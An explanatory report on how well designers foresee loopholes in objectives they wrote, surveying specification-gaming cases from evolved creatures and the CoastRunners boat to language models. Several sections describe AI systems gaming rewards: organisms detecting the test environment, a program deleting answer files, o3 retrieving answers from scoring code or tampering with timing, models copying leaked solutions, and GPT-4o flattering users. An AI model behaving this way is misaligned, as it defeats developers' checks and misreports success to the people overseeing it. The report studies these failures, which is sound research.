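# How well designers foresee loopholes in objectives they wrote themselves

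## Objectives, loopholes and what it means to foresee them

In machine learning, an objective is a written measure of success that people use to train or select a system. It may be a formula, the score in a video game or a set of automatic tests that a program must pass. The designer (the person or team that wrote or chose the objective) usually uses it as a proxy for what they want. For example, someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for reducing the mess its camera can see, but the robot could then score well by hiding things in cupboards. Researchers call this specification gaming. Whether designers could have foreseen such a result depends on what they knew beforehand and on what counts as foreseeing it.

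### How a system comes to score well

Designers of learning systems usually write an objective and let an optimizer search for behaviour that scores well on it, rather than programming the behaviour step by step. Artificial evolution is one such optimizer. It scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, keeps the best, varies them at random and repeats the process.

Reinforcement learning is another, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. A system (the "agent") acts in an environment, such as a game, over a series of time steps. Its policy is the rule that says what it does in each situation. After each step a reward function gives a number, the reward, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run:

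$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step. Training changes the policy by trial and error to increase the return. The designer's intended goal affects the result only so far as the reward function and the rest of the set-up capture it. Because the return is a sum, a small reward that the system can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one that it can collect once.

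Some objectives instead measure error, which training reduces. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, uses the same three terms for both kinds of objective. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is what the designer builds into the system, and the "revealed specification" is what the system actually does.

From here on, this report uses the AI company DeepMind's definition of specification gaming, given in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) as behaviour that meets an objective as literally written "without achieving the intended outcome". A loophole is whatever makes this possible, and an exploit is the behaviour that uses it. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), an earlier list covering both evolution and reinforcement learning, reserved the term for clear hacks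 and left out solutions that are merely poor, so a robot that just walks badly would not count.

In reinforcement learning, exploiting a loophole in the objective is usually called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a practical daily issue for practitioners. In one of its examples, a language model learns to write long explanations because its grader, the program that assigns the score, gives long answers higher marks.

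### CoastRunners

The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems handle racing games.

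The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon instead of racing. It turned in a large circle there, knocking over three targets again and again, and timed its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

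Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the route has 60 targets worth one point each, finishing earns no extra points, and a lap of the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns three points. A boat that hits every target on the route and finishes scores 60. A circling boat matches that after 200 seconds and gains three more points with each further lap. Which boat scores higher depends on how fast the targets come back and how long a run lasts, and the objective "maximize the game's score" specifies neither.

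Accounts differ on what kind of objective this was. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward for behaviour thought to help, added to speed up learning. But the OpenAI team did not add these points. It used the score that came with the game, which was standard for game-playing agents at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. So the designers chose their objective rather than writing it, and they may not have known every rule behind the score.

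### What a designer can know

A designer can know the text of an objective without knowing much about the environment in which the system will be scored. In CoastRunners, the reward was the game score. The loophole depended on the environment, where targets reappear, three of them sit close together in a lagoon, and fire and collisions do too little harm to outweigh the points gained by circling. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function by analysing it alone.

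Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a designer who has read only the reward function has not read the whole specification. But a designer cannot examine everything in an environment. They imagine a system that optimizes road traffic, whose designers have assumed that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. The designers need not have stated that assumption, and it is more likely one of the details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

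Even experts can know an objective and its environment completely without knowing which behaviour scores best. The board game Go is an example, since its rules are brief and players can see the whole position. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that went against what Go players learn from childhood. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. It was not an exploit, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win, so a surprise alone does not prove that an objective has a loophole. Designers train an optimizer to find the best-scoring behaviour, and they would often have no need to if they could work it out by reflection.

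Spotting a loophole is usually easier than finding the best possible behaviour, though, because the designer only has to find one easy route to a high score, whether or not a better one exists. Anyone who knew that the targets in CoastRunners reappear could have worked out on paper that circling might score well. OpenAI attributes the problem to the layout of the targets, which suggests a gap in what the team knew about the environment. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the team overlooked the reappearing targets or knew about them but didn't realise that they made circling worthwhile.

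### General and specific foresight

General foresight is the expectation that an objective has some loophole. Specific foresight means naming, before training, the loophole that the system will use. Designers can easily have the first without the second, and Amodei is an example. Six months before the post about the boat, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* of objectives with a "clever 'easy' solution" that satisfies the formula and defeats its purpose. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that, if rewarded for an environment free of messes, might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, remembers that Amodei was delighted to discover what the boat did: "It explains the safety problem." Amodei recognized the kind of problem at once, but nothing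 in either account suggests that anyone had predicted the boat's particular loophole.

One could be stricter and say that the team's general foresight lapsed too. People can believe that objectives often have loopholes without distrusting the one they are using, and the team worked on the assumption that this score could be trusted.

Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and they advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to expect loopholes. It compares a written reward function with the true one, which scores what the designer really wants, and calls the written one "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition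 is very strong. Expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions increase in different directions, some change nearly always raises one and lowers the other. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

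The theorem leaves open whether an optimizer will ever reach a harmful policy, and how much harm that policy would do. But it makes the existence of loopholes easy to predict in general. A designer who says "there will be some loophole" about every objective will seldom be wrong, but will learn very little about any of them.

A designer fails at general foresight by treating a high score as proof of success and arranging no other check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the training reward. A designer who does that has acted on general foresight, even without knowing what will go wrong. For CoastRunners, counting finished races would have been a sufficient check.

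Rudner and Toner advise policymakers to ask what kinds of perverse behaviour an objective could encourage. To count as specific foresight here, an answer should identify the mechanism. "The targets come back, so circling a group of them may score more than finishing" would count, even if it named the wrong part of the track, but "the boat may do something odd" is too vague. A designer who warns of a different loophole, one that is real but never used, has not shown specific foresight by this standard, though the warning may still have been useful.

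A designer's silence about loopholes is harder to score, because the designer may have searched and found none, or nobody may have thought to search. OpenAI mentions no search before training in its post. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable team failed to notice this loophole during its ordinary work, but weak evidence about what it would have found if it had set aside an afternoon to look.

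A prediction is also better evidence of foresight if it was written down before training. Once people have watched the boat circle, the loophole looks obvious, and they may misremember having expected it. A note written before training cannot be influenced by the outcome, and nobody can later reword a vague worry to match what happened. The note also preserves the wrong guesses, which matter because somebody who listed forty possible loopholes, one of them correct, has shown less foresight than somebody who listed only the correct one.

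By this standard, even the CoastRunners record is second-best evidence, because the team described its assumption after seeing the result. The description is credible because the team had earlier put the game into a benchmark for racing, which would have made little sense if it had expected the score to reward something else. Memory alone is less reliable. When Clark retold the story almost nine years later, the boat drove through a single high-score barrel in the centre of the course and set itself on fire so that it could hit the barrel again. In the 2016 account, there are three targets in an isolated lagoon, and the boat scores well despite the fires. The change doesn't affect the point of Clark's speech, but a judgement about whether somebody foresaw a particular loophole can depend on details that small.

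### Why designers are a useful test

The larger question is whether a person who fully understands an AI system's honest statement of its own goal could recognize the dangers of pursuing that goal. The argument linking this question to designers' record of foreseeing loopholes needs separate treatment.

Designers are in about the best position possible to foresee loopholes in their objectives. Nobody deceived them about the objective, and they had every reason to want it to work. Typically, they wrote it themselves and knew every term in it. If they still miss what it rewards, the cause cannot be a lie or a misread word. CoastRunners is an imperfect example because the game's makers devised the score. Reward functions and fitness functions that designers wrote themselves are a cleaner test.

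## Surprises in artificial evolution and reinforcement learning

Researchers in artificial evolution usually write their own fitness functions, and many have a story about one that went wrong. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes of surprise from the people involved. They think the most common kind is probably a fitness function that selected something other than what the experimenter intended. Reinforcement learning has produced similar stories. The designers had usually overlooked something about the environment, left out a constraint that no human would need to be told, or trusted a grader that a useless result could satisfy.

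### What the environment made possible

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground velocity over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like crawl, but the creatures became tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

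A rough calculation shows why tall creatures scored well. When a rigid tower of height $h$ topples, its centre moves about $h/2$ sideways, which over ten seconds is an average velocity of $h/20$. A creature 20 metres tall would average one metre per second without taking a step, and one of 40 metres would average two. The fitness function did not include height. Height helped because the simulation had gravity and allowed creatures to grow and to start upright, all of which Sims had built in himself. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to collapse before the scoring began.

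Peter Krcah later bred creatures in a different simulator to jump as high as possible, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, on which a motionless tower scores almost nothing. Some of the new scores were nearly ten times better than before. When he looked at the creatures with those scores, he found a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and turned over in the air, so that the foot ended up far above the ground.

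Sims and Krcah at least had a simulated world whose contents somebody had written down. The circuit in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) evolved on a laboratory bench. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times per second. He also wanted it to work without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. A computer wired ten transistors together through programmable switches, measured what came out and bred from the best circuits. The fitness function was:

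$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz} \\ a & \text{if } f \le 60 \text{ Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ and $f$ are the output's average strength and frequency over 20 samples taken within two thousandths of a second, and $k$ is a constant. The bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness. The term $a$ on its own is a shaping reward. In early trials Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, but a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so evolution had nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was just noise.

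Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within one percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were radios that used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Over two thousandths of a second, the signals were steady enough to earn a good score.

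The designers had thought about stray signals. British mains electricity hums at 50 hertz, so they gave no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or less, to be sure they were measuring oscillation rather than hum. But they missed another signal that a circuit might pick up from the room. Anyone reading the formula could work out that amplified noise would earn something, but to predict the radio, they would also have to know what was broadcasting in the laboratory and that the circuit board could serve as an aerial.

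Bird and Layzell do not report a fix, and they treat the radio as a discovery about how new sense organs might evolve. Some other circuits on the same board worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground, and some stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because people simulate only what they think matters.

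A designer can also know the relevant fact and fail to connect it with the reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark built from small battles in the war game StarCraft II. Each learned agent commands one unit, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The designers wanted agents that win, but their default reward gives points for damage and kills as well as a bonus for victory. Damage to an enemy's shield counts as well as damage to its health, and the shields of enemy units of the Protoss race grow back when they are not under attack. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare such units when they could have destroyed them, let the shields recover and shoot them down again, repeating the cycle.

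*SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lighter remake of the benchmark, explains how the original scales its reward, and this makes the size of the loophole easy to work out. Suppose the enemy army starts with total health $H$ and total shields $S$, and the bonuses add up to $B$. The benchmark divides every reward by $H + S + B$ and multiplies it by 20, so that a plain victory returns exactly 20. Each time the agents let all the shields grow back and shoot them down again, they gain a further

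$$\frac{20\,S}{H + S + B}.$$

If shields make up a third of the total, three such cycles are worth as much as a second victory. Dharna and colleagues report that the team patched the exploit but do not explain how. According to *SMAClite*, agents in the benchmark can still collect a reward of more than 20 because of regeneration.

Samvelyan and colleagues mention in their paper that Protoss shields regenerate. The paper came out after the experiments, so it doesn't prove that they had this in mind when they wrote the reward. But regeneration is a basic rule of the game, which the designers didn't need to discover. The loophole appears only when a reward for shield damage is combined with shields that regenerate. Such a reward is sensible if shields stay down, and regeneration does no harm if the reward is for winning.

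### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Even an objective that measures exactly the result the designer wants can have a loophole. The StarCraft team found one in experiments without the extra points for damage and kills. The benchmark's simplest reward gives +1 for winning a battle, which was what the designers wanted, and −1 for losing it. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were going up and training seemed to be on course. When the team looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The game's own AI then took over and fought rather well.

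The designers had not specified that the learned agents must do the fighting themselves, which nobody would think to tell a human player. The exploit was also hard to catch with a second measure. Counting victories would not have exposed it, as counting finished races would have exposed the boat in CoastRunners, because the agents' side really did win, so somebody had to watch. The designers changed the simulator's boundary rules so that the built-in AI could not step in. Units in the ordinary game return fire automatically, but the published benchmark also disables this for the agents' units so that agents have to find their own tactics.

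Specialists can leave out constraints because they know them so well. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball. The fitness function was the physicists' own thoroughly checked model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search achieved very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed it. After the physicists ruled out overlapping atoms, the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

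Every physicist knows that atoms do not sit on top of one another, but the model did not include this fact, presumably because nobody had ever used it on an arrangement like that. Lehman and colleagues give two more examples. Christian Gagné's team evolved a lens system that met the formal specification and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to work out the layout of underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, with a standard criterion from geology as the fitness function. The resulting layouts had excellent scores, but an expert who looked at them said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Lehman and colleagues conclude that such solutions often seem so ridiculous to experts that they do not think to exclude them.

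A written constraint may have a loophole of its own. GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution. In one project, researchers limited how much processor time each candidate program could use, to keep programs from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program computes nothing, but the researchers had wanted programs that finish.

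### Graders that a useless result could satisfy

GenProg's usual fitness function is the number of tests that a candidate program passes. When researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, they wrote tests to check whether the output was in order. For an output list $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the condition is roughly

$$x_i \le x_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

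GenProg's solution was a program that always returned an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only that no neighbouring pair in the output was out of order, and an empty list has no pairs. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a requirement that a human programmer asked to repair a sorting routine would hardly need in writing. Somebody could have found this loophole by reading the objective, without knowing anything about the environment.

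In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations with nothing unusual, many perfect scores appeared at once. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and when the files were missing, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. Comparing an output with the correct answer is a reasonable objective. The loophole came from giving the candidates permission to delete the answers and from how the scoring code handled missing files.

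A grader can also fail when it tests a system under conditions that differ from normal ones. Charles Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete) adapt to high mutation rates. He needed to stop them from simply evolving to copy themselves faster. So after every mutation, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Ofria expected replication rates to stay level.

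Ofria used a separate test environment to remove organisms that replicated faster than their ancestors. Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise. After some confusion, he found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then varied the test inputs at random, as in the normal environment, which slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time, at random. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally stopped relying on the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the population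 itself and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, which worked.

A reward learned from human judgments can also have loopholes, even though the person judging knows what the task is for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person watches pairs of short video clips and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. The system infers a reward function that would explain these choices, so nobody has to write one, and trains an agent on it by reinforcement learning. It then shows the person more pairs of clips where it is most uncertain. In one task, a robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that viewpoint.

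The people judging the clips knew what grasping was but lacked information about depth, because they saw the scene from only one side. The objective was in effect "look like a grasp from this camera", although nobody had written it that way. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, which OpenAI says solved the problem. The post does not mention how the team discovered the problem.

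### One reward in several environments

The best direct evidence that a loophole depends on the environment as well as the objective comes from researchers who kept the objective the same and changed the environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders get a reward of +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Each game lasts 240 steps, and during the first 40 percent the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward.

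In the first versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away backwards, holding it in front of them so that the seekers never saw them. They could keep running forever, so they always won. The designers put walls around the area and added a penalty, which in the published version takes 10 points from an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square.

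Baker and colleagues then tried seven versions of the finished game, which differed in the number of players, boxes and walls. In the richest version, the agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. In two versions with no walls and one agent per side, there were only two stages, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. Someone who knew the reward could not have predicted which of these behaviours would appear without also knowing the version of the arena.

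This team also left an unusually good record of what it foresaw. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the researchers had predicted that the agents would run, chase and build forts out of boxes. They were also not surprised when the seekers used ramps to climb into the forts, or when the hiders responded by dragging the ramps away and locking them in place. The researchers thought this stage, reached after about 110 million games, would be the last.

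After about 380 million games, the seekers began to surf. A seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort. Two rules of the simulation made this possible. An agent can push itself in any direction even when it is off the ground, and an object moves with the agent that grabs it, so an agent standing on a box can grab it and push both along. The researchers had written both rules, but OpenAI says in its post that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". If the team had stopped training at 200 million games, it would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that its prediction was right.

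The designers did not remove surfing, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before they built a fort. The researchers seem to have had mixed feelings about surfing, since the paper counts it as one of the six stages of strategy that are its main result but also lists it among the unwanted ways in which agents exploited inaccuracies in the design. In some games, hiders also pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and out of the arena.

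In a further experiment, Baker and colleagues varied the objective instead. The seekers earned three points for each piece of food they collected, and the hiders lost three. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers were frozen, to push them into a corner and box them in. This kept the food safe, so it was a loophole only in the sense that the team had wanted large forts, but the researchers say it surprised them completely. The objective also included a small penalty for hiders who came too close to the outer wall. When the team removed the penalty, the behaviour appeared twice as fast. When they extended the penalty to the whole game, the behaviour still appeared but took twice as long. Under every version of the penalty, the seekers remained motionless and easy to push during the preparation phase.

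### What happened after a repair

Some exploits need only a simple fix. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn from experience which foods were poisonous. The networks that scored best had almost no connections and ignored the food in front of them. The researchers had presented food and poison alternately, so a network could get every answer right by doing the opposite of whatever had last been correct. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

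Dharna and colleagues also include in their collection an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play the video game Pokémon Red. The game rarely gives rewards, so Whidden added one for exploration. The system stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded the agent whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. Whidden expected this to send the agent out into the game's world. The agent left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden studied the spot and saw animated water, flowers and people walking about. These kept producing slightly different screens, so the agent could earn rewards more easily there than by taking the road to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent moved on.

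Dharna and colleagues point out that this loophole required a reward for novelty, a game with random animations and an agent that sees individual pixels. An agent that only registered "there are flowers here" would have earned no more novelty reward by staying. The loophole was also easy to fix, because a new town changes far more of the screen than a moving flower does, and a single threshold could separate them.

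Four of the tasks described here (Krcah's jumping creatures, Ofria's organisms, the carbon atoms and hide-and-seek) produced another exploit after the first repair. In another four (Sims's falling creatures, the alternating foods, the robot hand and the Pokémon agent), the first repair seems to have been enough. GenProg and StarCraft are hard to count. For GenProg, Lehman and colleagues say only that changes to the fitness function or limits on the programs "eventually" worked. For StarCraft, Dharna and colleagues present the agents' escape from the controlled area as happening after the shield repair, but Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaping rewards, so the two exploits may have been largely unrelated. Researchers chose which of these stories to tell, so the even split doesn't show how often repairs fail in general. Some accounts may also mention no further exploit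 only because the researchers stopped looking.

The failed repairs are still informative, because a designer who changes an objective after seeing an exploit is predicting that the new version will work. By then the designer knows how the last exploit worked and has reviewed the objective with it in mind. Krcah had just seen a tall body defeat one measure of jumping, and he then wrote another that a tall body could also defeat.

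Designers in these cases often foresaw some specific ways their set-ups might go wrong but missed the one that mattered. Ellefsen's team had already randomized which foods were poisonous in each generation, so that networks could not inherit the answers. That blocked one shortcut but left another, the alternating order. Layzell guarded against mains hum but not against radio, and the hide-and-seek team correctly predicted several stages before the one it missed.

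It is hard to tell in advance which repairs will last. Most of the lasting ones removed whatever the exploit had depended on, such as the energy of a tall starting position or the judges' poor sense of depth. Among those that failed, Krcah's replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another, and the physicists' ruled out one impossible arrangement in a model that allowed others. But Ofria's first repair also removed what the exploit had depended on, the fixed inputs, and in the same experiment organisms still evolved that could pass the new test by chance.

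## Surprises in the training and testing of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. So they train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, where each answer the model writes gets a score. The score may come from user approval, another model used as a grader, or automated tests of code the model writes.

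The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, whereas a language model can usually explain what its developers want. In coding tasks, it can often also read the surrounding files, sometimes including the program that scores it. Dharna and colleagues argue that such models still have the problems of earlier systems and can make them worse.

### Approval from users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what happened, says ChatGPT's default personality is meant to be useful, supportive and respectful. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

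OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

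A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, the rewards are

$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as approval's share, $w$, is below one third. Two changes that each give approval a share of 0.2 would both pass if tested separately. Together they raise $w$ to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores 0.72 against 0.68 for the frank one.

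OpenAI had found each change beneficial individually, and the combined update also did well in its standard tests, which did not measure sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model liked it. But such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so OpenAI was partly testing for the same user approval it had just trained the model to get. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway, on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began a full rollback the next day.

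OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. But the team had no test for sycophancy, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had predicted that this particular reward signal would cause it. Specific foresight requires predicting the mechanism, so this counts as a miss, though a closer one than the CoastRunners case.

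### A model as the grader

People are slow and expensive graders, so developers often use another model to grade answers instead. A designer can then know exactly what the grader is supposed to reward without knowing which answers it will score highly.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions that asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. OpenAI built a reward signal to encourage it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this signal as a reward model, a model that scores answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and that nobody at the company knew it was doing so.

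The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in its answers asked the investigators to check for them. They found that the word "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers, which did not seem alarming. Goblins were much more common a few months later, with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that answers in the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT's answers. When the company compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures, the Nerdy reward tended to score those with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked.

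Reading the instructions for the personality would not have revealed this, but a routine comparison of the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers might have, even if nobody had thought to look for goblins.

A grader can also be too lenient. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen language model on several kinds of task together, including office work in which it called software tools to handle email, calendars and documents. The grader, which relied partly on another model, gave too little weight to badly formed calls that did nothing. At training step 93, one run received the full reward of 1.0 even though the system had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office runs contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed soon afterwards.

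Zhang and colleagues required evidence that calls had worked and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each formatting error, down to a minimum of zero:

$$r' = \max(0,\; r - 0.1\,n)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $n$ the number of errors. Under this rule, the first ten errors can lower the reward but later ones don't, so a run with 90 errors scores no worse than one with 11. The reward fell again by step 146. The team went back to an earlier version of the model and cut the permitted turns from 150 to 50, but there was another collapse at step 187. After that, the first badly formed call ended the run with no reward, and training stayed stable until at least step 270.

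Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this separately from reward hacking, since the grader failed to discourage broken calls but did not reward them. Still, a knowledgeable team needed three attempts to write an objective that discouraged them, even though the team could see the failure each time.

### Automated tests on code

Tests seem more objective than opinions, whether the opinions belong to people or to models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how developers usually build coding tasks for reinforcement learning. They take a public software project in which somebody has fixed a bug, return the project to its state before the fix, and give the model a description of the bug. Hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, decide the reward:

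$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all hidden tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Somebody has already written a correct answer, so the objective depends on the assumption that the model can reach neither that answer nor the tests from its environment.

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, which quotes notes that models wrote to themselves while training on coding tasks. Rogero reprints some of them. One model noted that the tests checked only the final result, so it could skip the calculation and report success, and then wrote "Let's hack." A designer who looked only at the test results would have recorded the task as solved.

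The most useful of these cases for judging foresight are those in which designers had looked for loopholes beforehand. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had tried out its tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 exploited a loophole in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 exploited a loophole in every run. Some solutions retrieved the correct answer from the scoring program, and others interfered with how the program compared answers or measured time.

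METR suggests o3 may have exploited loopholes more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there. METR found the exploits by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the runs. When it compared the two methods on an older model, each missed cases the other caught, so the true rates may be well above those it reported. METR does not list the loopholes it had closed before testing o3, so the record leaves out the ones it foresaw.

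Testing the tasks on people could not have revealed much about such exploits. METR pays its human testers for high scores, yet it knows of only one who used an exploit like o3's. It occasionally saw people cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

A designer who expects a loophole but cannot name it might tell the model not to use one. METR tried this on one task, with 20 runs for each version of the instructions. With the original wording, o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs. The rate was still 80 percent when METR asked it not to cheat, 70 percent when asked not to reward hack, and 95 percent when asked to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended. These differences are a few runs each and may be due to chance. None of the instructions came close to solving the problem, although o3 seemed to understand them. When METR asked it ten times whether one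 of its exploits was in line with what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

Zhang and colleagues discovered leaked answers in environments that they had built themselves. In CodeWorld, their set of tasks about adding features to existing software, models found copies of the finished code in places such as build folders, installed packages and caches. In one early training run, 12.33 percent of all attempts did this, and 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned any reward. If $c$ is the share of attempts that earned a reward, then

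$$0.4284\,c \le 0.1233, \qquad \text{so } c \le 0.29.$$

Because at most 29 percent of attempts succeeded, copying in one attempt out of eight could supply more than two fifths of the successes the model learned from.

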